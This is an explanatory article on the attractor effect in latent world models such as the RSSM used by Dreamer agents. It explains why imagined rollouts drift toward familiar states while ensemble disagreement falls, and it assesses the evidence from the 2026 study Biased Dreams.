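# The attractor effect in latent world models

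## How a latent world model imagines the future

The attractor effect is a tendency for the predictions of certain learned simulators to drift toward situations that were common in their training data when they predict many steps ahead from an unfamiliar situation. The simulator's uncertainty estimate falls during the drift even if the real environment is changing in a different way, so a wrong prediction can look reliable.

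A world model is a neural network, or several trained together, that predicts what an environment will do next if an agent takes a given action. A latent world model makes these predictions in a compressed internal code instead of in raw observations such as camera images. Engineers build world models because real experience is slow and expensive to collect, and because a robot can practise inside a model without breaking anything. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) reported the attractor effect in world models of simulated robots. One of its test tasks, Cheetah Run, is a convenient example of how such a model works.

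### From camera image to latent state

Cheetah Run is a task in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies and tasks. A flat figure with one front leg and one back leg has to run forward as fast as it can. At each time step the agent chooses an action, which sets how hard to drive each joint. The simulator then moves the body and returns a reward that rises with forward speed. The agent's observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture from a virtual camera, not the positions of the joints.

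That picture consists of 12,288 numbers, many of which describe the background. A single picture also doesn't show how fast each leg is moving, which is information the agent needs. An encoder network therefore combines the picture with a memory of earlier pictures and actions to produce a latent state, a short list of numbers that represents the current situation. In the basic model that Berger and colleagues trained, the list has 230 entries.

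Three other networks use the latent state. The transition model takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. The reward predictor estimates how much reward the cheetah earns in that state. The decoder turns the latent state back into a picture. It is mainly useful during training, because if it can redraw the scene from the latent state's 230 numbers, those numbers must contain what mattered in the scene. After training, the agent can plan or practise without drawing any pictures.

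Separating the transition model from the reward has a practical advantage, which Oh (2026) treats as central to the subject in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*. The transition model captures how the environment behaves, regardless of the agent's goal. An engineer who wants the cheetah to jump instead of run can, at least in principle, keep the transition model and replace only the reward.

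### The recurrent state space model

The best-known latent world model is the recurrent state space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an agent named PlaNet, and the later Dreamer agents built on it. Write $z_t$ for the latent state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $o_t$ for the observation and $r_t$ for the reward. The RSSM then has four parts, each of which outputs a probability distribution:

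- the representation model $q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains the encoder and infers the latent state with the help of the new picture;
- the transition model $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, which predicts the same latent state without the picture;
- the observation model $p(o_t \mid z_t)$, which is the decoder;
- the reward model $p(r_t \mid z_t)$.

A prior is a probability distribution before new evidence arrives, and a posterior is the distribution updated with that evidence. The transition model computes the prior, and the representation model computes the posterior.

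The latent state itself has a deterministic component, which acts as the memory, and a random component. Hafner and colleagues gave reasons for wanting both. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random one has trouble carrying information across many steps, because noise enters at each of them. (The notation above leaves the memory out, as Berger and colleagues also do for simplicity.)

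For training, the model receives recorded sequences of pictures, actions and rewards. An optimiser adjusts all four parts together to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t) + \log p(r_t \mid z_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\big] \Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_q$ is an average over latent states from the representation model. The sum is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded data. Its first half is larger when the decoder can reconstruct the image and the reward model can recover the reward from the latent states.

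The second half contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL term, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same. Suppose the cheetah's foot catches on the ground. The transition model, which had no picture, predicted another smooth stride, but the representation model uses the picture to infer that the body is tumbling forward. The two distributions are far apart, so the KL term is large, and the optimiser changes the networks so that the next prediction is closer to the observation-corrected state. The optimiser can also narrow the gap by moving the corrected state somewhere easier to predict, though a state that discards too much of the picture does worse on the reconstruction half of the sum.

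In 2018, Hafner and colleagues noticed a limitation of this objective. The KL term trains the random part of the transition model only on one-step predictions. Each prediction starts from a state that a real picture has just corrected, so the learning signal never passes through a chain of several predicted states. This would not matter if the one-step model were perfect, since perfect steps add up to a perfect sequence. But a network of limited capacity can't predict perfectly, and the best fit for single steps is generally not the best fit for long sequences. They devised an additional multi-step term, called latent overshooting, which helped several model designs, though their final agent, with the RSSM, did not need it.

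### Predicting with and without new pictures

A rollout is a sequence of predicted states. In a prior rollout, which researchers also call imagination, the transition model starts from one latent state, predicts the next, and uses each prediction as its next input, with no further pictures. In a posterior-informed rollout, a real picture corrects the latent state at every time step, so the transition model only predicts one step beyond the latest correction. If the simulated cheetah trips, a posterior-informed rollout shows the fall as soon as the next picture arrives, while a prior rollout shows it only if the transition model predicted it.

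Rollouts also differ in where the actions come from. In a closed-loop rollout, the policy, the network that chooses what the agent does, picks each action based on the current latent state, so it can react if the predicted cheetah leans too far forward. In an open-loop rollout, the actions are written down or recorded beforehand and stay the same whatever the model predicts. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), which presented the first Dreamer, used open-loop prior rollouts to illustrate its model's accuracy. The model received five pictures from a sequence outside its training data, then only the actions for the next 45 steps. The predicted pictures stayed close to the real ones, but the paper shows only two such sequences, so they are more an illustration than a test.

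Dreamer trains its policy on closed-loop prior rollouts. The rollouts have to be prior because the recorded pictures show only what followed the actions the agent took at the time. A better policy will choose other actions, for which no pictures exist, so the transition model predicts the consequences. The rollouts have to be closed-loop because the aim is to improve the policy's own choices, and a fixed list of actions would leave the policy with no influence on the outcome. Latent rollouts also have computational advantages. They take up little memory, so Dreamer can run thousands in parallel, and because every part is a neural network, the optimiser can calculate directly how a small change in an action would alter later predicted rewards.

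Each of these rollouts starts from a latent state that the representation model inferred from recorded experience. After that, the rollout gets no correction from the real environment. The policy learns from the rewards that the reward model assigns to the predicted states, accurate or not.

### How errors grow

Small errors grow over a prior rollout because each prediction becomes the input to the next, a problem called compounding model error. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.01 and the dynamics amplify any existing error by 10 per cent. The total error is about 0.16 after 10 steps and about 11.6 after 50. Without the amplification, it would be 0.5 after 50 steps.

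The usual precaution is to keep rollouts short. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports that most methods that learn from a world model stop after 1 to 20 steps. In a one-legged hopping experiment in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), the learned model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but policies trained on rollouts of that length did worse than policies trained on shorter ones. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit.

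A fixed limit is imprecise, since a model may be reliable for 50 steps from one state and for two from another. Researchers would prefer a warning signal that varies with the state, so they distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) defines both. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system itself, such as sensor noise, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine how the system behaves. If the training data hardly ever show the cheetah on its back, the model's predictions for that position have high epistemic uncertainty, even though the simulator's physics there is regular.

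A single network can learn to output a variance with each prediction, which captures aleatoric uncertainty. However, Chua and colleagues point out that this variance is arbitrary for inputs unlike the network's training data.

### Ensemble disagreement

The common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several predictors on the same task, with different random starting weights and usually with different samples of the data or a different order. The predictors learn to give similar answers where data are plentiful, but where data are scarce their answers differ because of their different starting weights. The spread of their answers is called the ensemble disagreement.

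In this made-up case, five predictors each estimate the cheetah's speed one step ahead, in metres per second. The spread of their predictions is the sample variance, which is the sum of squared distances from the mean, divided by four.

| Input | Five predictions | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Cheetah on its back | 1.0, 3.0, 4.0, 6.0, 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

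The variance is 900 times larger for the unfamiliar position, and a program could use it to end the rollout or discount the predicted reward. The calculation does not use the cheetah's real speed.

The RSSM does not include such an ensemble. Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that RSSM agents succeed without explicitly estimating epistemic uncertainty, and attribute this to a side effect of a flaw in how the RSSM infers its latent states. Researchers who want an explicit estimate train additional predictors alongside the world model.

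### Joint angles and latent codes

Disagreement's reputation comes from simpler models that work on the proprioceptive state, which consists of the body's own physical variables, such as joint angles and velocities. For the cheetah, such a model takes the angle of each joint and the speed of each limb and predicts the same quantities one step later. It needs no encoder, and every number has a fixed physical meaning, so anyone with the simulator can check a prediction directly.

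Chua and colleagues used five networks of this kind. Their method matched Soft Actor-Critic, a strong method without a world model, on half-cheetah with only an eighth as much data. Half-cheetah is closely related to Cheetah Run, but its agent receives the physical variables. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) turned uncertainty into a penalty. They subtracted from the predicted reward a multiple of the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble output for its own prediction. This measure is related to disagreement but does not compare the networks' predictions with one another. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version of the penalty to real robots.

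A plausible reason ensembles work well here is that when a long rollout of joint angles goes wrong, it typically becomes unstable and reaches values that never appeared in the training data. The predictors disagree on these inputs, so high error and high disagreement tend to occur together.

In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) used disagreement in latent world models for the opposite purpose. Their agent, Plan2Explore, was rewarded for seeking out states on which five one-step predictors differed, because it had the most to learn there. In a latent model, though, the predictors take codes from a learned encoder and learn to predict other learned codes. Their agreement indicates that the next code is easy to predict from the present one. It doesn't show that the code still corresponds to the position of the cheetah's legs, and Berger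 and colleagues argue that much of the work on latent ensembles assumed this correspondence.

### Latent world models in 2026

The RSSM is still in wide use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a common structure for latent world models, and Berger and colleagues describe it as a widely used and computationally efficient baseline. They also name several alternatives: TD-MPC2, a world model for continuous control tasks such as robot movement; DINO-WM, which predicts in the feature space of a pretrained image network; and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without human labels.

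*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which replaces the RSSM of earlier Dreamer models with two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. One compresses video frames into codes and the other predicts the codes. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A later revision of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the recordings total 2,500 hours and that the new model generates predictions more slowly than the earlier ones. Dreamer 4 still trains its policy on closed-loop rollouts that start from recorded situations and receive no further observations.

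## What the attractor effect is and how it was observed

A prior rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, which mathematicians call iterating a map. The word "attractor" comes from the study of where such iterations end up and has an exact meaning there. Berger and colleagues use it more loosely, which affects how much their experiment can establish.

### Attractors, basins and contractions

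Let $f$ be a function that turns the current state into the next one, and let $f^n(x)$ be the state after $n$ steps from a starting point $x$. *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), a chapter of lecture notes on dynamical systems, gives three conditions for a closed set of states $A$ to be attracting:

- $f(A) = A$, so a state inside the set stays inside it.
- A trajectory that starts close enough to $A$ stays close to it forever.
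- Around $A$ there is a region from which every trajectory converges to $A$.

The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points whose trajectories converge to $A$. For a marble rolling around a bowl with friction, the attractor is the resting place at the bottom, and every point inside the bowl belongs to the basin. An attractor can also be a cycle, such as the usual swing of a wound clock's pendulum, which resumes after a small push.

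These conditions concern unlimited numbers of steps, so nobody can observe them directly, but one step can be enough to show that an attracting set exists. If a single application of the map sends every state in a closed, bounded region strictly inside that region, it is a trapping region and must contain an attracting set.

Mathematicians have not agreed on a single definition of an attractor. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, argued that existing definitions were too restrictive and left no convenient way to describe where most points go. His definition drops the stability condition. It requires that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive probability of ending up at the attractor, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting points. This is closer to something an experimenter can estimate, by running many rollouts from random states and recording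 where they end.

A contraction is a map that brings every pair of points closer together. For some number $k$ below 1,

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le k\,|x - y| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

If a map is a contraction on the number line, or on any other space without gaps, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point and that every trajectory converges to it, so the basin is the whole space. But a map can have an attractor without being a contraction. For example, two cheetahs that start half a stride apart can settle into the same gait and remain half a stride apart, whereas a contraction would shrink the distance between them toward zero.

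### The looser sense in *Biased Dreams*

Berger and colleagues use "attractor" for a bias in the predicted transitions. Rollouts that start in unfamiliar parts of latent space tend to join the "dominant transition flow", the movement that most of the model's rollouts follow. Berger and colleagues do not prove that a fixed point or a basin exists, and they leave a formal description of the mechanism to future work.

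The textbook definition would be hard to apply to their model in any case. Their rollouts last 50 steps, and a trajectory that stays in a region for 50 steps might leave it later. The RSSM also draws part of each latent state at random, so a given state has many possible successors. And in a closed-loop rollout the policy, written $\pi$, picks the actions, so each step depends on two networks:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, \pi(z_t)).$$

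The convergence could come from the transition model, from the policy, or from the combination.

A working definition of the attractor effect therefore needs two conditions. The latent rollout moves toward a well-supported region, meaning a part of latent space that appears often in the training data, and the real environment does not make the corresponding move when the agent takes the same actions. The second condition is needed because a rollout that moves toward such a region may be predicting the environment correctly.

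In dynamics, the word "attractor" only describes where typical trajectories go and does not imply a force. *Attraction and Repulsion* explains the term this way in response to evolutionary biologists who disliked it because it seemed to them to imply a mechanism guiding evolution toward a goal.

### A one-dimensional illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, not data from the study. The real state is a single number that stays at 5. All the training data lie within 0.1 of zero, and the learned map multiplies the state by 0.8. The map looks excellent on the training data because its one-step error there is never more than 0.02, but at 5 its one-step error is 1.

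The map is a contraction with $k = 0.8$. Its only fixed point is 0, which lies in the middle of the training data and has the entire number line as its basin. Starting from 5, the model predicts $5 \times 0.8^n$ after $n$ steps.

To add an uncertainty estimate, suppose the ensemble members have learned slightly different slopes, such as 0.79 and 0.81. From the same current state $x$, they predict $0.79x$ and $0.81x$, which differ by $0.02x$.

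| Step | Real state | Predicted state | Error | Ensemble disagreement about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.64 | 3.36 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.54 | 4.46 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 |

Over the first ten steps, the ensemble's disagreement falls by a factor of about nine while the error climbs to 4.46. The disagreement is calculated correctly, since the members do make almost the same predictions near zero, but the real state isn't near zero.

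A real observation at every step would prevent the drift. Each correction would return the state to 5 and the model would predict 4, so the error would stay at 1 and the disagreement at 0.10. This is the one-dimensional version of a posterior-informed rollout.

The example assumes a slope below 1 and does not explain why training would produce one. An RSSM also has hundreds of dimensions and could contract in some of them while stretching in others.

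### The set-up of the experiment

Berger and colleagues published their study in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal in August 2026. They used four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Cheetah Run; Cartpole Swingup, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright; Hopper Hop, which has a one-legged body; and Walker Run, which has a two-legged one.

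Berger and colleagues trained two kinds of RSSM on each task. In the Gaussian version, the random component of the latent state consists of 30 numbers drawn from normal distributions. The categorical version, which follows later Dreamer agents, replaces them with 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. Both versions have a deterministic memory of 200 numbers. They left out most of the other changes in the later agents to study the effect of the latent code itself.

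Each combination of task and model had five training runs with different random seeds, each lasting a million environment steps. A run began with five episodes of random actions. The agent then added one episode of its own behaviour, with some noise in the actions, to the training data after every 100 model updates. As the agent improved, competent movement presumably made up a growing share of the data. The well-supported region of a model trained on Cheetah Run would then consist largely of running.

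The uncertainty estimate came from five predictors outside the world model. Each learned to predict the next value of the deterministic memory from the current latent state and an action. Training them did not affect the world model or the agent. Because they predicted only the memory, the estimate covered only that part of the next latent state.

The evaluation used 1,000 random starts per training run and rollouts of 50 steps. The agent repeated each action for two simulator steps, so each rollout covered 100 simulator steps. In the closed-loop rollouts, the policy chose actions deterministically, without exploration noise, but the latent dynamics remained random.

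Berger and colleagues compared familiar starts, the states with the lowest ensemble disagreement, with OOD starts, those with the highest. Open-loop prior rollouts helped find uncertain transitions because randomness in the latent dynamics moves the imagined body away from the recorded one. The recorded actions soon no longer suit the imagined body's position, as when a leg receives the command to push off while it is still in the air. To measure error, the researchers used ten starts of each kind per training run and ran ten rollouts from each start.

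### Latent motion in two dimensions

To plot a 230-dimensional path in two dimensions, Berger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a cloud of points is most spread out. They projected the memory and the mean of the random component (or, in the categorical model, its most likely values) together onto the two leading directions.

Each step of a rollout becomes a short movement in a plane. The researchers divided the plane into small cells and grouped the movements by cell, which gave a field of arrows showing the direction of movement across the plane. They then drew example paths over the arrows from a familiar start and an out-of-distribution (OOD) start.

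In Cheetah Run, the path from the familiar start followed the main current, while the path from the OOD start began away from it and then joined it. Berger and colleagues had expected OOD starts to expose unstable predictions, as they do in models of joint angles and velocities. They report similar patterns in the other tasks and in both the Gaussian and the categorical RSSM, so the result does not depend on one body or one type of latent code.

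For contrast, they made the same kind of plot for a proprioceptive ensemble from Infoprop, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The ensemble modelled the half-cheetah task in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Its OOD rollout became unstable, with predictions moving away from the familiar region and both the error and the uncertainty becoming large. A limit on the uncertainty could have stopped that rollout, but it would have let the RSSM's rollout continue because the RSSM's disagreement was falling.

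### How much the plots can establish

Berger and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as qualitative. The plots contain no measured rate of convergence and no estimate of how many OOD starts join the main current.

A two-dimensional plot can also hide a large difference between latent states. Suppose ordinary running moves the latent state by up to 10 units along two directions, and a cheetah on its back differs from a running one by 6 units along a third. A plot of only the first two directions can show the fallen cheetah in the middle of the running cycle, even though its latent state is 6 units away. PCA is more likely to omit the third direction when most of the plotted rollouts show ordinary behaviour, because it then selects the directions in which ordinary behaviour varies. Measuring the distance from each predicted state to the nearest training states in all 230 dimensions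 would avoid the problem.

A further difficulty is that Berger and colleagues use ensemble disagreement to identify both well-supported regions, where it is low, and OOD starts, where it is high. So the finding that rollouts travel from OOD starts to well-supported regions is close to the finding that disagreement falls along the way. Some fall is likely even without an attractor, because unusually high values of a fluctuating quantity are usually followed by lower ones. This effect, regression to the mean, could account for part of the early drop. Counting nearby training states would measure familiarity without relying on the ensemble.

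An earlier version of the paper offers a partial check, because its OOD starts did not depend on disagreement. For three of the four tasks, Berger and colleagues designed them by hand as body positions that are physically possible but unlikely in training. They chose the familiar start by its closeness to its 100 nearest neighbours in the recorded data. The OOD path again joined the main current. However, that version describes the example paths as posterior trajectories, which are corrected at each step using real images. If that description is accurate, the paths show how the encoder represented a real recovery and are only weak evidence of where an uncorrected rollout would have gone.

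The comparison with the proprioceptive ensemble can't isolate a cause because the two models differ in too many ways. The ensemble receives joint angles and velocities, while the other model learns from images and has a memory. They also model different versions of the cheetah, with different agents. In the earlier version of the paper, the ensemble's OOD example was the rollout with the highest predictive uncertainty among many random ones, and selecting for uncertainty favours rollouts that have become unstable. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same task and start them from the same body positions. An RSSM that receives joint angles instead of images would help separate the effect of the input from that of the architecture.

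In the current version, the OOD states occurred in the model's own rollouts, in the environment on which it had trained. The researchers did not make the floor slippery, lengthen a leg or put an obstacle in the cheetah's way, so they did not test whether latent rollouts drift in the same way when the environment itself changes.

### A running gait is also an attractor

Suppose the real state in the one-dimensional example also shrinks by a fifth at every step. The predicted states and the disagreement stay as they were in the table, but the error is now zero throughout. The more basic problem is that nobody could tell these two cases apart by looking at the model alone.

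Cheetah Run may well resemble the second case. A good trained policy keeps the body running and corrects small stumbles. If the real cheetah lands awkwardly and is back in its normal stride a second later, the gait is an attractor of the real system (the body, the physics and the policy), and an accurate world model should predict the recovery.

A result in *Attraction and Repulsion* supports this expectation. If the real dynamics have a trapping region around the gait, any map that stays close enough to them throughout that region has the same trapping region, and its attracting set lies near the original. A model that did not return to the gait from inside this region would therefore be inaccurate. The result concerns deterministic maps, so it applies to an RSSM only by analogy.

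The attractor effect is a problem for starting states from which the real cheetah does not recover. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) studies the general problem of learning a system with several attractors. Such a system has separate basins, and data from one can differ systematically from data from another. The cheetah might have one basin that leads to running and another that leads to lying on its back with its legs kicking. A model trained almost entirely on running has little information about the second basin or its boundary with the first. A false pull occurs if the model's running basin extends across that boundary, so that the model predicts recovery for a cheetah that actually stays down. The model can also get the timing wrong. If the real cheetah needs 40 steps to get up and the imagined one needs 5, both end in the same gait, but the prediction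 is wrong for 35 steps.

### Telling a recovery from a false pull

The obvious way to tell them apart is to start the real body from the same state as the model and give it the same actions. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, made this comparison with 512 recorded trajectories. It started the world model from the same real states and gave it the actions that the vehicle had carried out. The latent predictions stayed consistent with the real environment over short horizons, then accumulated error. This design would suit a test of the attractor effect, but the test needs many starts from rare situations, and a random sample of recorded trajectories contains mostly familiar ones.

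Berger and colleagues made the comparison in the other direction by running the policy inside the model, then replaying its actions in the simulator from the corresponding body position. The predicted and simulated bodies moved apart while disagreement from OOD starts fell to the familiar level, so at least some of the apparent recovery was false. But the bodies also moved apart after familiar starts, so growing error alone can't distinguish a pull toward familiar states from ordinary compounding model error.

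Replayed actions have a complication of their own. After the imagined cheetah has begun to recover, the policy selects actions for a cheetah on its feet. If the simulated one is still on its back, those actions do not help it, although the policy might have righted it if it had received real pictures. Replaying the actions tests whether the model predicted their consequences correctly. To find out whether the real system would have recovered, a researcher has to let the policy respond to real observations from the same start. Running both versions from a large set of starts would sort the second kind of result into four groups:

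| | Real cheetah returns to its gait | Real cheetah does not |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined cheetah returns to its gait | Correctly predicted recovery | False recovery |
| Imagined cheetah does not | Missed recovery | Correctly predicted failure |

A model whose errors had no preferred direction would produce both missed and false recoveries, whereas an attractor effect should produce many more false recoveries than missed ones.

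The direction of the error can also be tested in single steps. The transition model predicts one step from an unfamiliar latent state that a real picture has just corrected, and the next real picture is used to infer where the latent state actually went. If the predicted movement consistently points toward the nearest training states more strongly than the real movement does across many starts, the transition model is biased toward familiar states. In the one-dimensional example, the predicted movement is −1 and the real movement is 0. Compounding error can't produce this result because the test uses single steps, but the test does rely on the encoder to represent unfamiliar positions faithfully.

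A third experiment would replace the policy's actions with zero motor commands. A real cheetah given these commands slows down and comes to rest. If the imagined cheetah still returned to a running gait, the convergence would have to come from the transition model rather than the policy.

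## Why low ensemble disagreement does not show that a rollout is accurate

Ensemble disagreement is attractive because a program can calculate it at every step of a prior rollout without any new observations. When it is low, researchers usually conclude that the rollout is accurate. That conclusion depends on a chain of inferences:

1. The predictors agree about what follows from the current latent state and action.
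2. The training data therefore cover this latent state and action well.
3. The transition model's prediction is therefore close to the latent state that the representation model would infer from the next real picture.
4. If this is true at every step, the whole rollout matches the environment.

Liu, Peng and colleagues rely on this reasoning in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. They train a small ensemble alongside DreamerV3, a later Dreamer agent, and use its disagreement to mark where the world model's predictions stop being reliable. They flag an imagined step if the disagreement is unusually high for that point in a rollout, and discard the rollout if the share of flagged steps reaches a set limit. In a simulated highway-driving task, their agent covered 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, although its crashes were also more intense. They also rewarded the agent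 for exploring uncertain states, so these figures do not show whether the filter removed the right rollouts.

### From agreement to an accurate step

Networks tend to disagree where they have little data, but networks with the same architecture and training recordings can extrapolate in the same way. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* that agreement among models does not by itself show that the training data supports a transition. A state and an action can each be common in the data even though their combination is rare. For example, the training data for Cheetah Run might contain many cheetahs in mid-air and many strong pushes of the back leg, but hardly any strong pushes in mid-air.

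Good coverage leads to accurate predictions only if the networks can represent the dynamics. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) states this assumption for MACURA, a method that uses an ensemble to predict physical variables such as joint angles. If the networks are too small to model a foot hitting the ground, they may all learn the same wrong approximation, however much data they have.

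MACURA's model is itself an ensemble of networks. At each step of a rollout, MACURA picks one network at random and uses its prediction, so the disagreement measures how much the networks that generate the rollout differ. In an RSSM, a single transition model generates the rollout, and the ensemble is added to it. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe their ensemble as a separate module that learns to reproduce the latent dynamics of an already trained world model. The networks in such an ensemble can agree with one another and still differ from the transition model.

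The ensemble that Berger and colleagues trained predicts only the deterministic memory, which an RSSM updates before the next picture arrives. The five predictors therefore learn to reproduce a calculation inside the world model, and the next picture doesn't affect their target. Their disagreement can still indicate that a latent state and action are unusual, because they trained mostly on common ones, but it can't show that the world model predicts the wrong picture from a common state. Liu and colleagues instead trained their ensemble to predict the encoder's code for the next picture, and found that this worked better than predicting the memory or the random component.

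### Local uncertainty and global error

Even if low disagreement meant that each one-step prediction was accurate, the whole rollout could still be inaccurate, because each prediction starts from the rollout's latent state, which may not match the state of the real system. For example, if the real cheetah is on its back but the imagined one is running, the predictors may agree and correctly predict what a running cheetah would do next, while the rollout remains wrong about the real cheetah.

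This is the difference between local uncertainty, which concerns one transition, and global error, which is how far the rollout has moved from the real trajectory. Let $\hat z_t$ be the imagined latent state and $z_t$ the latent state that describes the real system. Let $\hat F$ be the learned transition and $F$ the transition that the real environment would produce in the same latent space. If randomness is ignored and both systems receive the same action, the error after the next step is

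$$\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} = \underbrace{\hat F(\hat z_t) - F(\hat z_t)}_{\text{new error}} + \underbrace{F(\hat z_t) - F(z_t)}_{\text{inherited error}}.$$

At best, ensemble disagreement estimates the new error. It does not measure the inherited error, which comes from the rollout already being in the wrong state and can be large even when the new error is zero. The attractor effect creates this situation by moving the rollout to a familiar state that the real system has not reached.

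A better ensemble can't solve this problem if its score depends only on the current latent state and action. Suppose one rollout reaches a running state because the real cheetah is running, and another reaches the same latent state after falsely predicting that a fallen cheetah got up. Both get the same score for the same action. In principle, the RSSM's memory could retain information about the fall, which would make the two latent states different. But the more completely the latent state, including that memory, converges to familiar states, the less of that information remains.

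An appendix to *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) analyses how one-step errors add up in a latent world model. Suppose the one-step error is never larger than $\epsilon$, and the learned transition multiplies the distance between any two states by at most $L$. After $k$ steps, the error is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

This bound levels off if $L$ is below 1, grows in proportion to the number of steps if $L$ equals 1, and grows geometrically if $L$ is larger. Even for a contraction, where $L$ is below 1, $\epsilon$ must bound the one-step error at every state the real system visits, including the rare ones. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the largest one-step error on the training data was 0.02, which would give a limit of 0.1. But the one-step error at the real state was 1, which gives a limit of 5, and the prediction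 eventually drifts that far from the real state.

The theory behind MACURA contains a similar gap. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that a large enough improvement inside the model is also an improvement in the real environment, provided the rollout stops before either the imagined or the real trajectory leaves a trusted region. But a program can observe only the imagined trajectory, so they assume that the two stay close. This approximation worked well in their experiments on physical variables. Under the attractor effect, however, the imagined trajectory can return to the trusted region while the real one stays outside it.

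### The disagreement measure

Each of the five predictors outputs a normal distribution $\mathcal N_i$ with a mean $\mu_i$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$, which describes the spread. To compare these distributions, Berger and colleagues use the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, following MACURA. The disagreement is the average over all pairs of predictors:

$$u(z_t, a_t) = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} D_{\mathrm{GJS}}(\mathcal N_i \,\|\, \mathcal N_j).$$

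For $M = 5$ predictors there are ten pairs. The divergence of a pair is

$$D_{\mathrm{GJS}}(\mathcal N_i \,\|\, \mathcal N_j) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal N_i \,\|\, \mathcal N_{ij}) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal N_j \,\|\, \mathcal N_{ij}),$$

where $\mathcal N_{ij}$ is a compromise between the two distributions. It is also normal, with

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \left(\tfrac12 \Sigma_i^{-1} + \tfrac12 \Sigma_j^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_{ij} = \Sigma_{ij}\left(\tfrac12 \Sigma_i^{-1}\mu_i + \tfrac12 \Sigma_j^{-1}\mu_j\right).$$

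The inverse of a covariance matrix is large if the distribution is narrow, so the compromise lies closer to the mean of the narrower distribution. The formula then averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences from the two predictions to the compromise. The result is zero if the predictions are identical.

The ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with an equal mixture of both. It has no exact formula for normal distributions, so it would have to be approximated at every step of every rollout. Nielsen (2019), in *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*, solved this by replacing the mixture with a geometric mean. The ordinary version never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, but the geometric version has no upper limit, as Nielsen (2025) notes in *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*. A disagreement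 of 3, for example, can therefore be judged high or low only by comparing it with other values from the same ensemble.

If two one-dimensional predictions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{GJS}} = \frac{(\mu_i - \mu_j)^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

For means that are 2 apart, this gives 0.5 if $\sigma$ is 1 and 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 2. Disagreement can therefore fall either because the predicted means move closer together or because the predicted distributions become wider. Berger and colleagues plot only the disagreement value, which combines both effects. Networks usually output narrower distributions for familiar inputs, which would raise disagreement. If disagreement falls as a rollout moves toward familiar states, the more likely cause is therefore that the means are moving closer together.

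### The error measure

The numbers in a latent state have no physical units, so Berger and colleagues added a second decoder that turns the latent state into body variables such as joint angles, but not the body's horizontal position. The decoder outputs a sine and a cosine for each angle because 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same position but far apart as numbers. Training it together with the world model could have changed the latent codes, but the agents performed about equally well with and without the decoder.

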